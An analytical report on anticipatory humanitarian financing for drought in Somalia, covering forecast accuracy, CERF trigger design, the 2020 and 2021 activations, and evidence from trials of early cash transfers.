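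A Phase 4 projection can be worth acting on even if such projections come true less than half the time. If they came true 40% of the time, they would exceed the 33% threshold for Wajir and the 13% threshold for southern Ethiopia, but not the 66% threshold that applies to Wajir if early aid works only half as well as planned. Acting on a wrong projection also often wastes less aid than the simple rule assumes. If the projection is one phase too high, the district is in Phase 3, where families still go short of food.

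In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET also projected the worst phases, 4 and 5, more often than the IPC did, for 20–30% of months compared with at most 10%. A donor who had promised to pay whenever a projection reached Phase 4 would have paid at least twice as often there using FEWS NET's projections. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* therefore advises agencies to recalibrate a plan before replacing one source with the other.

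Seyffer and colleagues could not score famine projections reliably because there were so few. Famine (Phase 5) made up less than 3% of the projections of Phase 4 or worse. The share of famine warnings in Somalia that prove correct is therefore unknown, although it is the number a donor would most like to have.

### Were the later assessments right?

These studies compare analysts' forecasts with analysts' later assessments, not with an independent measure of hunger. The forecasts and assessments may rest on some of the same data and assumptions. If the later assessments understate hunger, some apparent false alarms were correct warnings.

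Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, found evidence that IPC assessments underestimate acute hunger. The IPC had asked them in 2021 to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois. They analysed about 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering roughly a billion people, and looked closely at the 20% rule that decides whether an area enters Phase 3.

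Hunger doesn't change abruptly at the 20% threshold, so areas with 19% of people in crisis should be about as common as areas with 21%. The researchers found too many areas just below the threshold, which suggests that analysts with conflicting or noisy evidence tend to choose the milder classification. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Study Finds Global Hunger System Undercounts Crisis by 66 Million* gives the study's estimate as 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. If that estimate is right, the official count missed more than one in five of these people.

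Undercounting in IPC assessments can make projections look too pessimistic. Suppose FEWS NET projects Phase 3 for a district where 22% of people later go short of food. If analysts then estimate 19%, the district stays in Phase 2, and the correct projection counts as a false alarm. It is unclear how much of the pessimism in Somalia this explains, because the evidence of undercounting comes from IPC assessments around the world and concerns the line between Phases 2 and 3, while the pessimism in Somalia was strongest at Phase 4.

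Studies of forecast accuracy don't record missed crises in areas that nobody forecasts or assesses. In 2025, one in three people in crisis-affected areas lived outside the reach of official monitoring, according to the World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark*.

### How aid changes the score

Even a perfect measure of hunger would not show whether a warning had been right, because people act on warnings. Hope Michelson, a co-author of the undercounting study, told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". She meant that a good warning brings aid that prevents the crisis, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

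Forecasts look less reliable when donors succeed in preventing the famines they predict. Suppose forecasters issue ten famine warnings, all of which would have been right if nobody had acted. Donors respond to six and prevent those famines, so only four occur and the forecasters' precision appears to be 40%. A donor who used 40% as *p* would badly underestimate the danger, because the rule needs the probability of a crisis without early action, which here was 100%.

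The same problem can protect poor forecasters, who can credit aid whenever a famine they predicted doesn't come.

In practice the distortion is smaller than in this example, because projections already allow for expected aid and only unexpected aid makes them look too pessimistic. Seyffer and colleagues think the effect on their results was probably small, since agencies carried out few anticipatory programmes in Somalia in those years. Their argument does not account for ordinary emergency aid, which can also improve conditions before the next assessment.

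When a predicted famine does not occur, researchers can partly determine whether the forecast was wrong or aid prevented the famine. They can check the forecasts of rainfall, which aid cannot change, and of harvests and prices, which aid affects less than it affects hunger. They can also compare districts that had the same warning but received different amounts of aid. This comparison is difficult because agencies send most aid to the places that they expect to be worst off and can reach most easily.

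### Acting when the probability is low

So far we have treated the early response as a single decision to spend $85 million or nothing. Donors can instead split the response into parts and set a separate threshold for acting on each. The Wajir figures are enough to do this roughly.

| Early step in Wajir | Paid in advance | Saved if the drought comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy animals, provide fodder and veterinary care | $6m | $118m | 5% |
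| Buy the food early, at the lower price | $66m | $121m that late food would cost | 55% |

The livestock programme is cheap and can prevent large losses, so it is worth starting once the chance of drought reaches 5%. If it delivered only half the modelled benefit, the threshold would still be only 10%. Buying food early makes financial sense only when it will probably be needed, unless agencies can use it elsewhere. If they could recover half its value that way, the threshold would fall to about 38%. At a 20% chance of drought in the autumn, a donor using these figures would pay for the livestock programme and put off buying food until it knew more about the rains.

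In the table, late food is more expensive but just as effective, which is wrong if people die waiting for it. Counting those deaths would lower the threshold for sending food early, perhaps by a lot.

Bailey proposes a similar sequence for whole crises. At the first warnings, when uncertainty is greatest, donors would release a small sum for joint planning, and agencies would begin with no-regrets actions, which are worth their cost whether or not the crisis comes. As the evidence became stronger, agencies would move on to reducing the damage, then preparing for an emergency, and finally responding to one. Donors would agree in advance on the evidence required for each payment.

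A no-regrets action brings enough benefit in a normal year to cover *C*, so its threshold under the rule is zero. Wells may be an example. Cabot Venton and colleagues estimated that over 20 years a shallow well with a handpump in Wajir would return $26 for every dollar spent, largely through better health and less time fetching water. A deep borehole serving 5,000 people would return $6, and one serving 1,000 people would barely pay for itself.

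These estimates also show why the label "no regrets" can mislead. A shallow well can run dry in a drought, so the option with the best return may fail in the year people need it most. The label also doesn't account for other uses of the money. A well may be worth its cost in Wajir, but if the drought hits another district, people there might have needed the money more.

Preparation can also help agencies take later steps in time. In his 2013 study, Bailey recommends crisis calendars, which set out when each kind of aid is useful and whether agencies could deliver it in time. Agencies can store supplies near places at risk. WFP used a fund for buying food in advance to set up a supply line to the Sahel six months before the 2012 crisis peaked. If the forecast is wrong, agencies can send stored food elsewhere, although moving it costs money and some may spoil.

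Cheap early measures cannot replace a large response. Even on the model's generous assumptions, the full livestock programme would reduce the food shortfall of families in Wajir by less than a third. They would still depend on a donor deciding months later to fund the more expensive response.

Acting in phases can make delay easier to defend. An official who has paid for planning and a few wells can say that the government has responded, then wait for certainty before buying food. In March 2011, donors could have paid for the emergency aid that FEWS NET requested and set a date for deciding whether to pay for more. Unless donors set such a date and reserve money in advance, paying for the early steps does not commit anyone to the later ones.

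## How does money released by a pre-agreed trigger work?

Since 2011, aid agencies have tried to commit donors to early aid by agreeing, before any crisis is in sight, which forecast will trigger funding, how much money will be released, and what it will pay for. They call such aid anticipatory action. It differs from a fast emergency response, which starts only after the drought or flood has struck.

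OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, says in its pamphlet *Anticipatory Action Somalia* that such a framework consists of a trigger, an action plan and money arranged in advance. Each part addresses a different cause of the delay in 2011.

The trigger is a measurable condition, such as a forecast of poor rain over a given area, that releases the money. It is meant to let officials pay without waiting for proof of a crisis. In 2011, an official who paid early would have had to defend a personal judgement if the rains had come. With a trigger, the agreement already calls for payment, so officials have to explain a refusal to pay. Everyone who approved the threshold shares the blame for a false alarm.

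The action plan assigns each measure to a named agency and sets a date by which it must start. Agencies' contingency plans before 2011 rarely assigned tasks.

The money comes from a fund that has promised a sum in advance, so nobody has to launch an appeal or persuade headquarters first.

None of this would have lifted al-Shabaab's ban on WFP or protected aid workers from prosecution in the US.

### From small trials to a UN fund

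The Red Cross and Red Crescent network and WFP pioneered the approach under the name forecast-based financing, according to *Anticipatory action* (2022), a paper by OCHA staff. The first projects were small, and one reached 350 households. FAO and the Start Network, a group of charities, later set up similar schemes.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent still use this approach on a small scale in Somalia. In August 2024, their international federation's emergency fund allocated 530,533 Swiss francs to the Somali Red Crescent for drought. The federation's *Drought Early Action Protocol* (2024) sets aside 157,431 francs, about 30%, for readiness and storing supplies whether or not a drought comes, and 373,102 francs for action once the trigger is met. Even so, the federation reported in a May 2025 update that the Red Crescent could not repair a borehole as planned because spare parts were unavailable.

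OCHA brought much larger sums. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* traces OCHA's pilots to a March 2018 lecture by Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA. CERF, the UN's pooled emergency fund, which OCHA manages, initially committed up to $140 million to 12 pilots. They covered drought in Somalia, Ethiopia, Malawi and Chad, floods in Bangladesh, and cholera, according to Education Cannot Wait (2022). CERF was supposed to guarantee enough money to make each plan viable, and other donors were supposed to add to it.

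According to CERF (2025), the fund had paid out $147 million under these frameworks in 15 countries by 15 November 2025, reaching 6.1 million people at about $24 each.

CERF has promised $124.7 million to 25 frameworks, including some still under development, and pays for them from the same pool of money as its ordinary emergency grants. It can do this because the triggers should rarely be met together. Each framework is designed for a shock expected about once every three to five years, so if all 25 were active, CERF would pay out between $25 million and $42 million in an average year. In 2025, it had paid $38 million by mid-November.

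The risk is that many triggers could be met in the same year, perhaps because of a single global climate pattern. CERF is considering insurance for such years. The amount it has promised has grown from about $48 million in 2020, while its annual income has fallen from $624 million to a projected $410 million in 2025. Paying out everything it has promised in one year would take almost a third of that income.

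### Choosing the shock and what to measure

Designers of these frameworks usually start by choosing one hazard, because droughts and floods call for different aid. They need tested forecasts of that hazard and records from past years. OCHA decided against a formal framework for floods in South Sudan because it had neither validated forecasts nor enough data. The shock also has to be unusual, since CERF does not intend these frameworks to cover regular seasonal needs.

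The next choice is which indicator will trigger the payment. A seasonal rainfall forecast comes early and covers a single hazard, but it leaves out grain stocks, prices and everything else that determines whether poor rain leads to hunger. An IPC projection includes these factors, but it comes later, depends on analysts' judgement, and rises with hunger from any cause, including war and locusts.

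In Ethiopia's Somali Region, which borders Somalia, WFP and the government use a drought trigger. Drought indicators crossed the agreed thresholds in July and August 2025, and in September WFP activated its plan for the October to December rains, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Ethiopia*. IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, publishes a dashboard for the region with separate thresholds for moderate and severe drought. Agencies choose which measures to take based on the severity of the forecast.

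### Leaving enough time

Waiting for a more certain forecast leaves less time to deliver aid, so people designing a trigger need to know how long each measure takes. The figures below come from *Anticipatory Action Plan For Drought in Somalia* (2020), which OCHA, other UN agencies and their partners drew up.

| Measure | Time needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair boreholes | 4 weeks | $7.2m for 600,000 people |
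| Drill new boreholes | 4–6 weeks | $20m for 250,000 people |
| Hand out drought-tolerant seeds | 45 days in the south and centre, 90 in the north-west | $270–330 per household |
| Give cash | 30 days for registered families, 90 for others | depends on local prices |
| Treat sick livestock | 60–75 days | $0.40 per animal |
| Provide livestock feed | 120 days | $110 per household |

An agency that wants to feed livestock in July needs the money by March. OCHA says it selects only measures that agencies can carry out between the trigger and the best time for delivery. Preparation can make some slow measures faster. Registering families beforehand, for example, gets cash to them 60 days sooner. But CERF cannot pay for preparation before a trigger is met, so another donor has to, even in years when no drought follows.

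The measures on the menu would also cost much more than the budget. The water measures alone add up to about $47 million, three times what CERF first promised for Somalia. Someone still had to decide, after the trigger was met, which measures to pay for and where. In the version dated 23 June 2020, the section on choosing recipients was blank, to be filled in after the plan was first used.

### Setting the threshold

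To set a threshold, designers apply a proposed rule to past seasons and count how often it would have released money and how often a crisis followed. For example, a region might have records for 20 seasons, five of them droughts. A rule that releases money when the forecast chance of drought exceeds 40% might have done so in eight seasons, including four of the droughts. With a threshold of 50%, it might have released money in five seasons, including three of the droughts.

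The lower threshold catches one more drought but also gives two more false alarms, and the cost-loss rule can show whether that is worth it. But the lower threshold pays out every two and a half years on average, which is too often for CERF, while the higher one pays out every four years. The record is also very short, with only five droughts, so a single lucky forecast changes the share caught by 20 percentage points.

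OCHA's framework for Chad is an example of a fully specified trigger. Each month from March to June, officials check whether forecasters give at least a 42.5% chance of below-average rain from July to September across at least a fifth of the target area. In September, they make a final check of vegetation growth against a threshold of 80% of the long-term average. This check can catch a drought that the forecast missed, but it leaves much less time to act.

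Adding a second condition that can release money also makes payments more frequent. OCHA estimates that the forecast condition is met about once in 4 years and the vegetation condition once in 4.8. If the vegetation condition were met only in years when the forecast condition was also met, the framework would pay in 25% of years. If the two were unrelated, it would pay in about 41%. The real figure is probably in between, because poor rain reduces vegetation.

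### Automatic or not?

The last choice is how much discretion to leave once the condition is met. In October 2025, OCHA activated its hurricane framework for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast reaching the threshold. Hurricane Melissa made landfall five days later, and a discussion would have used up time that agencies needed.

Drought allows more time, and the Somalia plan sets out five steps:

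1. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia checks the trigger (one day).
2. The coordinator estimates the likely impact and cost, and the head of OCHA decides the total sum (two days).
3. Agencies adjust the plan and choose places and recipients (one or two days).
4. They submit their projects to CERF (five days).
5. CERF checks and approves them (four days).

The process should take only about two weeks. It isn't automatic, so officials can catch an error in the data, but they can also find reasons to wait, which a trigger is supposed to prevent.

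### Somalia's rule

Somalia's framework was OCHA's first. Planning began in early 2019, and the partners had a draft by September, according to Gettliffe (2021), in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*. The rule used the projections of FSNAU and FEWS NET, and had two conditions:

- The projected share of the population in Phase 3 or worse exceeds 20%.
- Either that share is projected to increase by a further 5%, or the share in Phase 4 or worse exceeds 2.5%.

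The planners chose Phase 3 because people at that stage are rapidly losing the assets they depend on for a living. They included the Phase 4 condition as a fail-safe. They wanted the rule to catch crises such as those of 2010–11 and 2016–17.

The World Bank, which OCHA hoped would add much larger sums, influenced the choice of a hunger indicator. Gettliffe reports that the two organizations had to reconcile different ideas about risk and preferences for different indicators, and settled on food insecurity as a proxy for the wider effects of drought. Some aid agencies became sceptical and felt the process had become less transparent.

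The rule was meant to settle arguments in advance, but its wording left too much room for them. The June 2020 plan omits the word "either", so a reader could take 2.5% in Phase 4 as sufficient by itself. OCHA's later pamphlet corrects this. Neither document makes clear whether "a further 5%" means five percentage points or 5% of the existing number. For early 2021, when FSNAU expected 2.65 million people to be in Phase 3 or worse, the first reading requires about 620,000 more people and the second about 130,000.

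### A drought plan in a year of floods

The projections came very close to the threshold in 2019. In May 2020 they passed it, with 22% of Somalis expected to be in Phase 3 or worse between July and September because of locusts, floods and Covid-19. CERF released $15 million in June.

Under the plan, the coordinator's first step includes asking whether drought was the main reason for the trigger, because otherwise many of the planned measures would not be useful. In 2020 drought was not the main reason, but OCHA released the money anyway. Its reasons included the principle that action should be the default once a threshold is crossed, the growing risk from three threats at once, and the chance to learn from a first activation. It also hoped to signal to other funds that they should act early.

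Agencies then had money for a different crisis from the one they had planned for. They had to reconsider which measures to use, where and when, and each of the three threats had its own timetable. Gettliffe observed their meetings and interviewed 24 people, 13 of them working in Somalia. Some were grateful for badly needed funds, and some were frustrated that months of planning for drought allowed so little flexibility. CERF paid faster than usual once it had the proposals. After that, a lack of capacity to do the work seems to have held the agencies back more than a lack of money. Gettliffe could not establish how much of the aid, delivered between July and December, reduced the harm in advance.

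The release is easy to defend as a way to get money to people who were about to need it. It was much weaker as anticipatory action, because the agencies lost the main benefit of deciding beforehand. In *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, her full paper on the pilot, Gettliffe stresses the importance of triggers specific to one kind of disaster. A rainfall condition would have prevented the confusion, but it would also have blocked the $15 million, and the framework could not have responded to a rise in hunger that its indicator had detected.

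A plan with separate lists of measures for drought, flood and locusts could have kept the broad trigger and still specified what agencies should do. It would have taken longer to write, and OCHA's staff point out that nobody can yet forecast well how several shocks combine.

### The 2021 activation

The second activation was for drought. The Deyr rains of 2020 were poor, and forecasters expected a poor Gu season. FSNAU projected that 21.5% of the population would be in Phase 3 or worse from April to June 2021, including 3.2% in Phase 4. Both figures exceeded their thresholds, the first by only 1.5 percentage points.

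CERF released $20 million to seven UN agencies, which worked with 45 partners. By CERF's count, they reached 661,166 people, about a quarter of those projected to be in crisis, at a cost of $30 each. The agencies and partners built 28 boreholes, repaired 12 shallow wells, gave seeds, tools and cash to 15,000 farmers, and gave further cash to about 110,000 people. CERF says its money was the first to arrive that year and encouraged other donors to give, but it doesn't estimate what they would have given otherwise.

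The release took about two months, though the process was designed to take two weeks. The threshold was met in February, according to PreventionWeb's *Listening to those in crisis*, but CERF released the funds in April. Under the plan's calendar, seed money was due in January if the Gu season looked poor. Delivery in the south needed 45 days, so seeds paid for in April would arrive in late May or June, when the Gu season is nearly over. Farmers could still have used them for the Deyr season.

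The Centre for Humanitarian Change's *Anticipatory action to mitigate drought-induced crises* (2022) reconstructed the warnings of 2020 and 2021 month by month. It concluded that agencies could have acted in August or September 2020, when forecasters expected two poor seasons in a row and FEWS NET issued an alert. The IPC-based trigger was not met until about six months later.

The signal was less clear at the time than it looks in that reconstruction. For the Gu season of 2021, climate models disagreed, and one regional forecast indicated average rain for much of Somalia. For *Anticipatory action in advance of 'wicked crises'*, Levine, Weingärtner and colleagues (2023) interviewed farmers and herders in three parts of the country as the crisis developed. These people's livelihoods followed so many different paths that the researchers doubt one trigger, one fund and one timetable can serve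 them all. A national threshold may also miss severe hunger in two or three regions, because the country's average may hardly change.

### What is in force now

CERF's November 2025 list of frameworks does not include one for Somalia. CERF normally commits money for two years at first, with the option to extend, and OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data lists only the 2020 and 2021 activations for Somalia. In November 2025, as forecasters warned of poor rain, CERF gave Somalia $10 million for what it called drought early action, aimed at 600,000 people, according to its background note on Somalia. Because no framework was in force, officials appear to have made a new decision to release the money rather than paying it under an earlier commitment.

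Somalia also has several smaller arrangements. Besides the Red Crescent's protocol, the charities Welthungerhilfe and CARE have a €300,000 drought plan for Somaliland, the self-governing north-west. It combines reports from communities, a drought index and the IPC's three-month projections, according to Welthungerhilfe (2026). Its first activation, from June to October 2025, reached about 27,900 people. WFP and the government's disaster agency have a flood plan for four towns, which they activated in October 2023 and April 2024, according to WFP's *Anticipatory action in Somalia* (2025). The UK is also providing $9 million over three years to subsidize drought insurance for the country, according to SONNA, the state news agency. Officials and aid agencies have been discussing a national framework for drought.

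### Would the rule have worked in 2011?

The Somalia plan was meant to detect another crisis like that of 2010–11. The rough calculation below applies its rule to that crisis, using figures given earlier, and is not a published result. In January 2011, FSNAU counted 2.4 million people in crisis, a fifth more than after the good Gu season of 2010, so the earlier number was about 2 million. The share of the population in crisis depends on which of two population estimates is used.

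| | Population of 7.5 million (UN, 2005) | Population of 9.3 million (Checchi and Robinson) |
|---|---|---|
| Share in crisis after the 2010 Gu season | 27% | 22% |
| Share in crisis, January 2011 | 32% | 26% |
| Increase | 5.3 points | 4.3 points |
| People in Phase 4 needed to pass 2.5% | 188,000 | 233,000 |

In the exercise, FSNAU's counts stand in for projections, and "in crisis" means Phase 3 or worse, although analysts at the time used an older edition of the IPC manual.

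The first condition was clearly met in January 2011. The second was also met if "a further 5%" means a 5% increase in the number of people, since that number had risen by a fifth. If it means percentage points, the result depends on which population estimate is right. The Phase 4 condition would probably have decided the result, because it required only 8–10% of the people in crisis to be in Phase 4, and the proportion in the 2021 projection was 15%.

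The rule would therefore very probably have released money on 26 January 2011, seven weeks before FEWS NET first raised the possibility of famine and almost six months before the declaration. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, about 21,000 of the estimated 258,000 deaths, less than a tenth, had occurred by then.

The $20 million released in 2021 equals only about 4% of the $530 million that agencies were requesting for Somalia in early 2011. At $30 per person, it would have reached just over a quarter of the people in crisis, and only once. CERF pays UN agencies, which then fund partners, but many of the organizations with the best access to al-Shabaab's territory worked outside the UN system. Paying an agency also doesn't guarantee that aid will be delivered, as CERF's 2010 grant to WFP had shown.

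The first row of the table shows that more than 20% of Somalis were already in crisis after the good rains of 2010, on either population estimate. The share would have been below the 20% threshold only if the population had exceeded 10 million. If the proportion in Phase 4 was similar to that in 2021, the whole rule was met in August 2010. Money released then would have been extremely well timed, because the next rains failed, but Somalia's ordinary level of hunger would have triggered the payment, not the coming drought.

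A fixed threshold of 20% does little to identify an exceptional year in a country that is always in crisis. CERF's framework for Somalia was nearly activated in 2019, and then was activated in each of its first two full years. If years were unrelated, a trigger designed for a one-in-four-year shock would be met in two consecutive years only about one time in 16. Bad years come in clusters, and 2020 and 2021 were both bad, so the two activations don't prove that the threshold was too low. However, a low threshold would produce the same pattern.

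The share of people in crisis was about the same at the end of a good season in 2010 as in February 2021, when Somalia was heading into one of its worst droughts in decades, so no single cut-off on this indicator can separate the two. Raising the threshold to 25% would have excluded the 2010 season on the larger population estimate and kept January 2011 on both estimates, but it would also have excluded February 2021, when the projected share was 21.5%.

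Designers could instead measure change against what is normal for the place and season, as the vegetation check in Chad does, and add a rainfall condition. The "further 5%" in Somalia's rule came closer to this, but the Phase 4 alternative allowed money to be released without meeting it. If designers had 12 years of projections for the same season, they could rank the years and pay only when the new figure would be among the three highest, or about every fourth year.

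A relative threshold has its own drawback. Hunger on a scale that would be an emergency in most countries counts as normal for Somalia, much as it did for donors before 2011. If two million people were usually in crisis, another year with two million in crisis would release no money, and those people would have to depend on the ordinary appeal.

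## Have pre-agreed triggers worked, and how do they fail?

Supporters of anticipatory action often treat as one three claims that need separate tests: that early aid is better than no aid, that it is better than the same aid given later, and that it saves money. To test the first claim, researchers compare families who received early aid with similar families who received nothing. A test of timing needs a comparison group that received the same amount later. A test of savings needs the full cost of acting early and of waiting, including money spent on crises that never came.

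Good tests are scarce because emergencies leave little time to set up a comparison. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes. Only 31 measured impact, and only eight of those concerned the emergency phase.

### Early cash compared with no cash

Pople, Hill and colleagues studied one of CERF's first pilots. In July 2020, forecasters expected extreme flooding along the Jamuna river in northern Bangladesh. When the forecast passed an agreed threshold, WFP used mobile money to send 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to 23,434 poor households. On average, the cash arrived a week before the water peaked in their area. In 2019, cash from CERF had arrived 100 days after the floods peaked.

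WFP had time to hire only one mobile money company, bKash. Households on the same aid lists whose bKash accounts were inactive or incorrect received nothing, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, they phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

Children had eaten at least three meals the previous day in about 84% of the selected households and 80% of the excluded ones. Average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in selected households and 2.0 in excluded ones. About 21% of selected households had moved their livestock to safety before the flood, compared with 17% of the others, and they lost slightly fewer animals and crops. Adults' diets in selected households were not clearly better at three months, but they were better in a smaller survey at five months.

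The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In the excluded group, 29% of households reported that an adult had gone at least one whole day without eating, and the early cash reduced this by 62%, to about 11%. But people were recalling the flood five months later. The 2021 version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, reported a reduction of 36%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

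The study was not randomised. Families with working accounts had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood, so some of the difference might have existed without the cash. The payment may also have worked partly by alerting families, since only 60% of the excluded households said they had received a warning.

The results make it likely that early cash was better than no cash. They provide little evidence about whether the timing mattered, because cash given after the flood might have helped just as much. Pople, Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot settle this.

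### The same cash, sooner or later

In *Fast Action for Floods*, the most direct test of timing, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either around the time of a flood or some weeks later. Each household received $115 in Nepal or $41 in Bangladesh, regardless of timing. The floods came in October 2022 in Nepal and July 2024 in Bangladesh.

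In Bangladesh, the early cash arrived two days before the flood peak, and the later cash about a month after it. In Nepal, WFP started paying the early group two days after the peak and the later group about six weeks after it. The Nepal results therefore compare fast relief with slow relief, not aid before a flood peak with aid after it.

The researchers surveyed about 6,900 households in the first of three rounds. They measured hunger in two ways. The food consumption score rises when a family eats from more food groups more often, and it gives nutritious foods extra weight. The coping index rises when a family skips meals, eats smaller portions or borrows food. The table shows the difference between the early and later groups, combining both countries.

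| | Only the early group had been paid | Both groups had been paid | Final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | +1.1 (2.4%) | +0.9, could be chance | +0.4, could be chance |
| Coping index (lower is better) | −1.1 (6.8%) | +0.1, could be chance | −0.9 in Bangladesh, not measured in Nepal |

The early group ate slightly better during and just after the flood. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh they had saved $3 more and borrowed $9 less. Once the later group received its money, the two groups looked much the same.

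After being paid, the later group caught up with the early group but did not overtake it, as it should have if cash only moved the benefit from one month to another. Christian and colleagues conclude that the early group gained several weeks of better food without being worse off later.

In Bangladesh, a third set of villages received cash two months after the peak. About six weeks after the first payments, the early group's food consumption score was still 2.25 points above that of these villages, which had not yet been paid. The early group's benefit had therefore not faded, so the similarity between that group and the one paid after one month can't be explained by the early benefit fading and the later cash doing nothing. The group paid after one month was also ahead of the waiting villages, but by an amount that could be chance.

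The trial gives good evidence that acting earlier in a flood is better, although the gains are small and mostly short-lived. Five of its ten authors work for WFP, which ran the programme, but random assignment and results from two countries make it much less likely that researcher bias produced the effect.

A trial in north-east Nigeria had more mixed results. In *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience*, Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,450 households to receive the same lump sum before or after the 2022 floods. The early group took more protective measures, but the two groups' short-term spending on food and other items did not differ significantly.

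The International Rescue Committee (IRC), the charity that paid the cash, reports that the post-flood payments studied in *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* arrived about two months later than planned, shortly before the final survey. Researchers therefore compared families who had spent much of their money with families who had just received it, which could have hidden a benefit from early payment. IRC also reports that early recipients reduced harmful ways of coping, such as skipping meals, more than the others did.

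GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, planned a larger trial in Bangladesh for 2026, covering more than 100,000 families, according to The Xylom. Some would receive $85 before a flood, some would receive it afterwards, and others would get only a warning. The warning-only group would help separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that a flood is coming, which the 2020 study could not do.

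### Drought

Earlier payments are not necessarily better in a drought. A farming family's need for food and cash changes over the year, and is often greatest in the lean season, when the last harvest has run out and the next is not ready. A family paid in March might have none of the money left by August. Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025), in *The Earlier the Better?*, therefore treat the best time to pay as an open question.

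A pre-agreed trigger was tested in Niger, where the government runs a drought programme that relies on satellite data. The trigger uses the Water Requirement Satisfaction Index, which estimates from rainfall whether a crop received the water it needed. The programme pays households if the index is 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* reports that this trigger was first met in November 2021. Monthly payments to 15,400 households began the following March. The trigger allows aid to arrive three to five months earlier than usual.

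One experiment randomly varied whether families received large payments before the lean season or the usual kind of aid during it. *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, the researchers' presentation in French, reports that the early payments tended to have the larger effect. This is the closest experimental evidence to Somalia's situation, but it comes from a single country.

Niger's programme also uses different information from the flood schemes. It pays after the growing season has failed but before hunger arrives. The equivalent in southern Somalia would have been to pay in January 2011, when FSNAU reported that the Deyr crops had failed, so donors would not have needed to trust a forecast of the next rains.

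### What happened in Somalia

Of the studies in Somalia covered here, only the one on WFP's flood plan had a comparison group. WFP paid about 80,000 people before the 2024 Gu floods, eight to ten days ahead of the date it expected flooding, and another 936 people three to four weeks after the floods. For its *Anticipatory Action Evidence Generation Report* (2024), WFP surveyed 577 households in the towns of Beletweyne and Jowhar.

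| | Cash before the floods | Cash after the floods | No cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households surveyed | 376 | 93 | 108 |
| Acceptable food consumption | 46% | 42% | 18% |
| Average coping index (lower is better) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Used emergency measures, such as begging | 22% | 29% | 27% |
| Displaced families | 16% | 18% | 32% |
| Relied on casual labour | 49% | 69% | 48% |

WFP's figures do not establish its conclusion that early cash was more effective than cash after the floods. The difference in food consumption between the two paid groups is four percentage points. Because the later group had only 93 households, a rough calculation puts the effect of paying early rather than later anywhere from 7 points worse to 15 points better. WFP's statistical test found a significant difference in food consumption, but it compared all three groups at once, so the unpaid group could account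 for the result. The differences in the coping index were not significant.

The gap between early cash and no cash is much larger, at 28 points, and may be too large to be the effect of the cash alone. In the randomised trial in Nepal and Bangladesh, early cash raised the share of households with acceptable food consumption by only 4.2 points. In Somalia nobody assigned the groups at random, and the unpaid group included twice as many displaced families as the early group. WFP also appears to have interviewed the early group at a different time from the others, so their answers may describe different weeks of the season.

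The floods were milder than WFP had expected. Participants in all six of its group discussions said they had not used the boats it had placed in advance. WFP took this as a sign that early aid had reduced the need for rescue, but a smaller flood would also have reduced it.

In 2020, CERF released $15 million for Somalia under a drought plan, although the crisis had other causes. The evidence on this activation comes from OCHA's *Beneficiary Assessment for Independent Evaluation of Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia* (2021), for which consultants surveyed people reached by four of the projects. Respondents gave average scores between 4.6 and 5.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend the aid to a friend, but 70% said it had improved their lives.

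People who received cash from WFP were the most likely to say the aid had come early, at 55%, compared with 36% for FAO's farming and livestock project and 30% for the International Organization for Migration's wells and boreholes. Respondents said they had known a crisis was coming 5 to 15 weeks in advance, so many of them expected it before the aid arrived. The hunger projection that triggered the funding covered July to September 2020, but WFP's cash project ran until January 2021.

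The cash project spent $155 per household to give each one $105, so about a third of the money went on delivery. Without a comparison group, OCHA could not establish how recipients would have fared with no aid, or with the same aid in October.

None of the work described earlier on the 2021 activation measured how much hunger the $20 million prevented. Somalia's two activations show that a fund can pay before a drought peaks. It remains unknown whether this left families better off than later aid would have.

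### Does acting early save money?

The claim about savings has the weakest support. OCHA reported that the 2020 payments in Bangladesh cost half as much to deliver as a similar response in 2019. IRC's cost brief on the Nigerian trial suggests that early cash may be more cost-effective, partly because little of the budget went on delivery. Both compare delivery costs. The modelled savings for Kenya and Ethiopia discussed earlier cover much more of the cost of a drought, but they assume that the drought always comes.

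Trials have so far avoided the expense of false alarms. Christian and colleagues chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, and serious floods followed in both countries. Their result therefore shows the value of acting quickly when the forecast is right. It doesn't measure the advantage of waiting, which lets a donor see which villages flooded and send all the money there.

A simple calculation shows how accurate a forecast must be to make up for this. Let the benefit of a dollar given late to a flooded family be 1. Let the benefit of the same dollar be *b* if it comes early, and *n* if it goes to a family that turns out not to be flooded. If *p* is the chance that a recipient is flooded, paying early does more good per dollar when

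*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *n* > 1

Suppose early cash does 30% more good than late cash, so *b* is 1.3, and cash for a family that escaped the flood does half as much good as late cash for a flooded one. Paying early is then better if *p* is above 63%. If cash given in a false alarm did no good, the threshold would be 77%. These benefit values are made up because no trial has measured all three.

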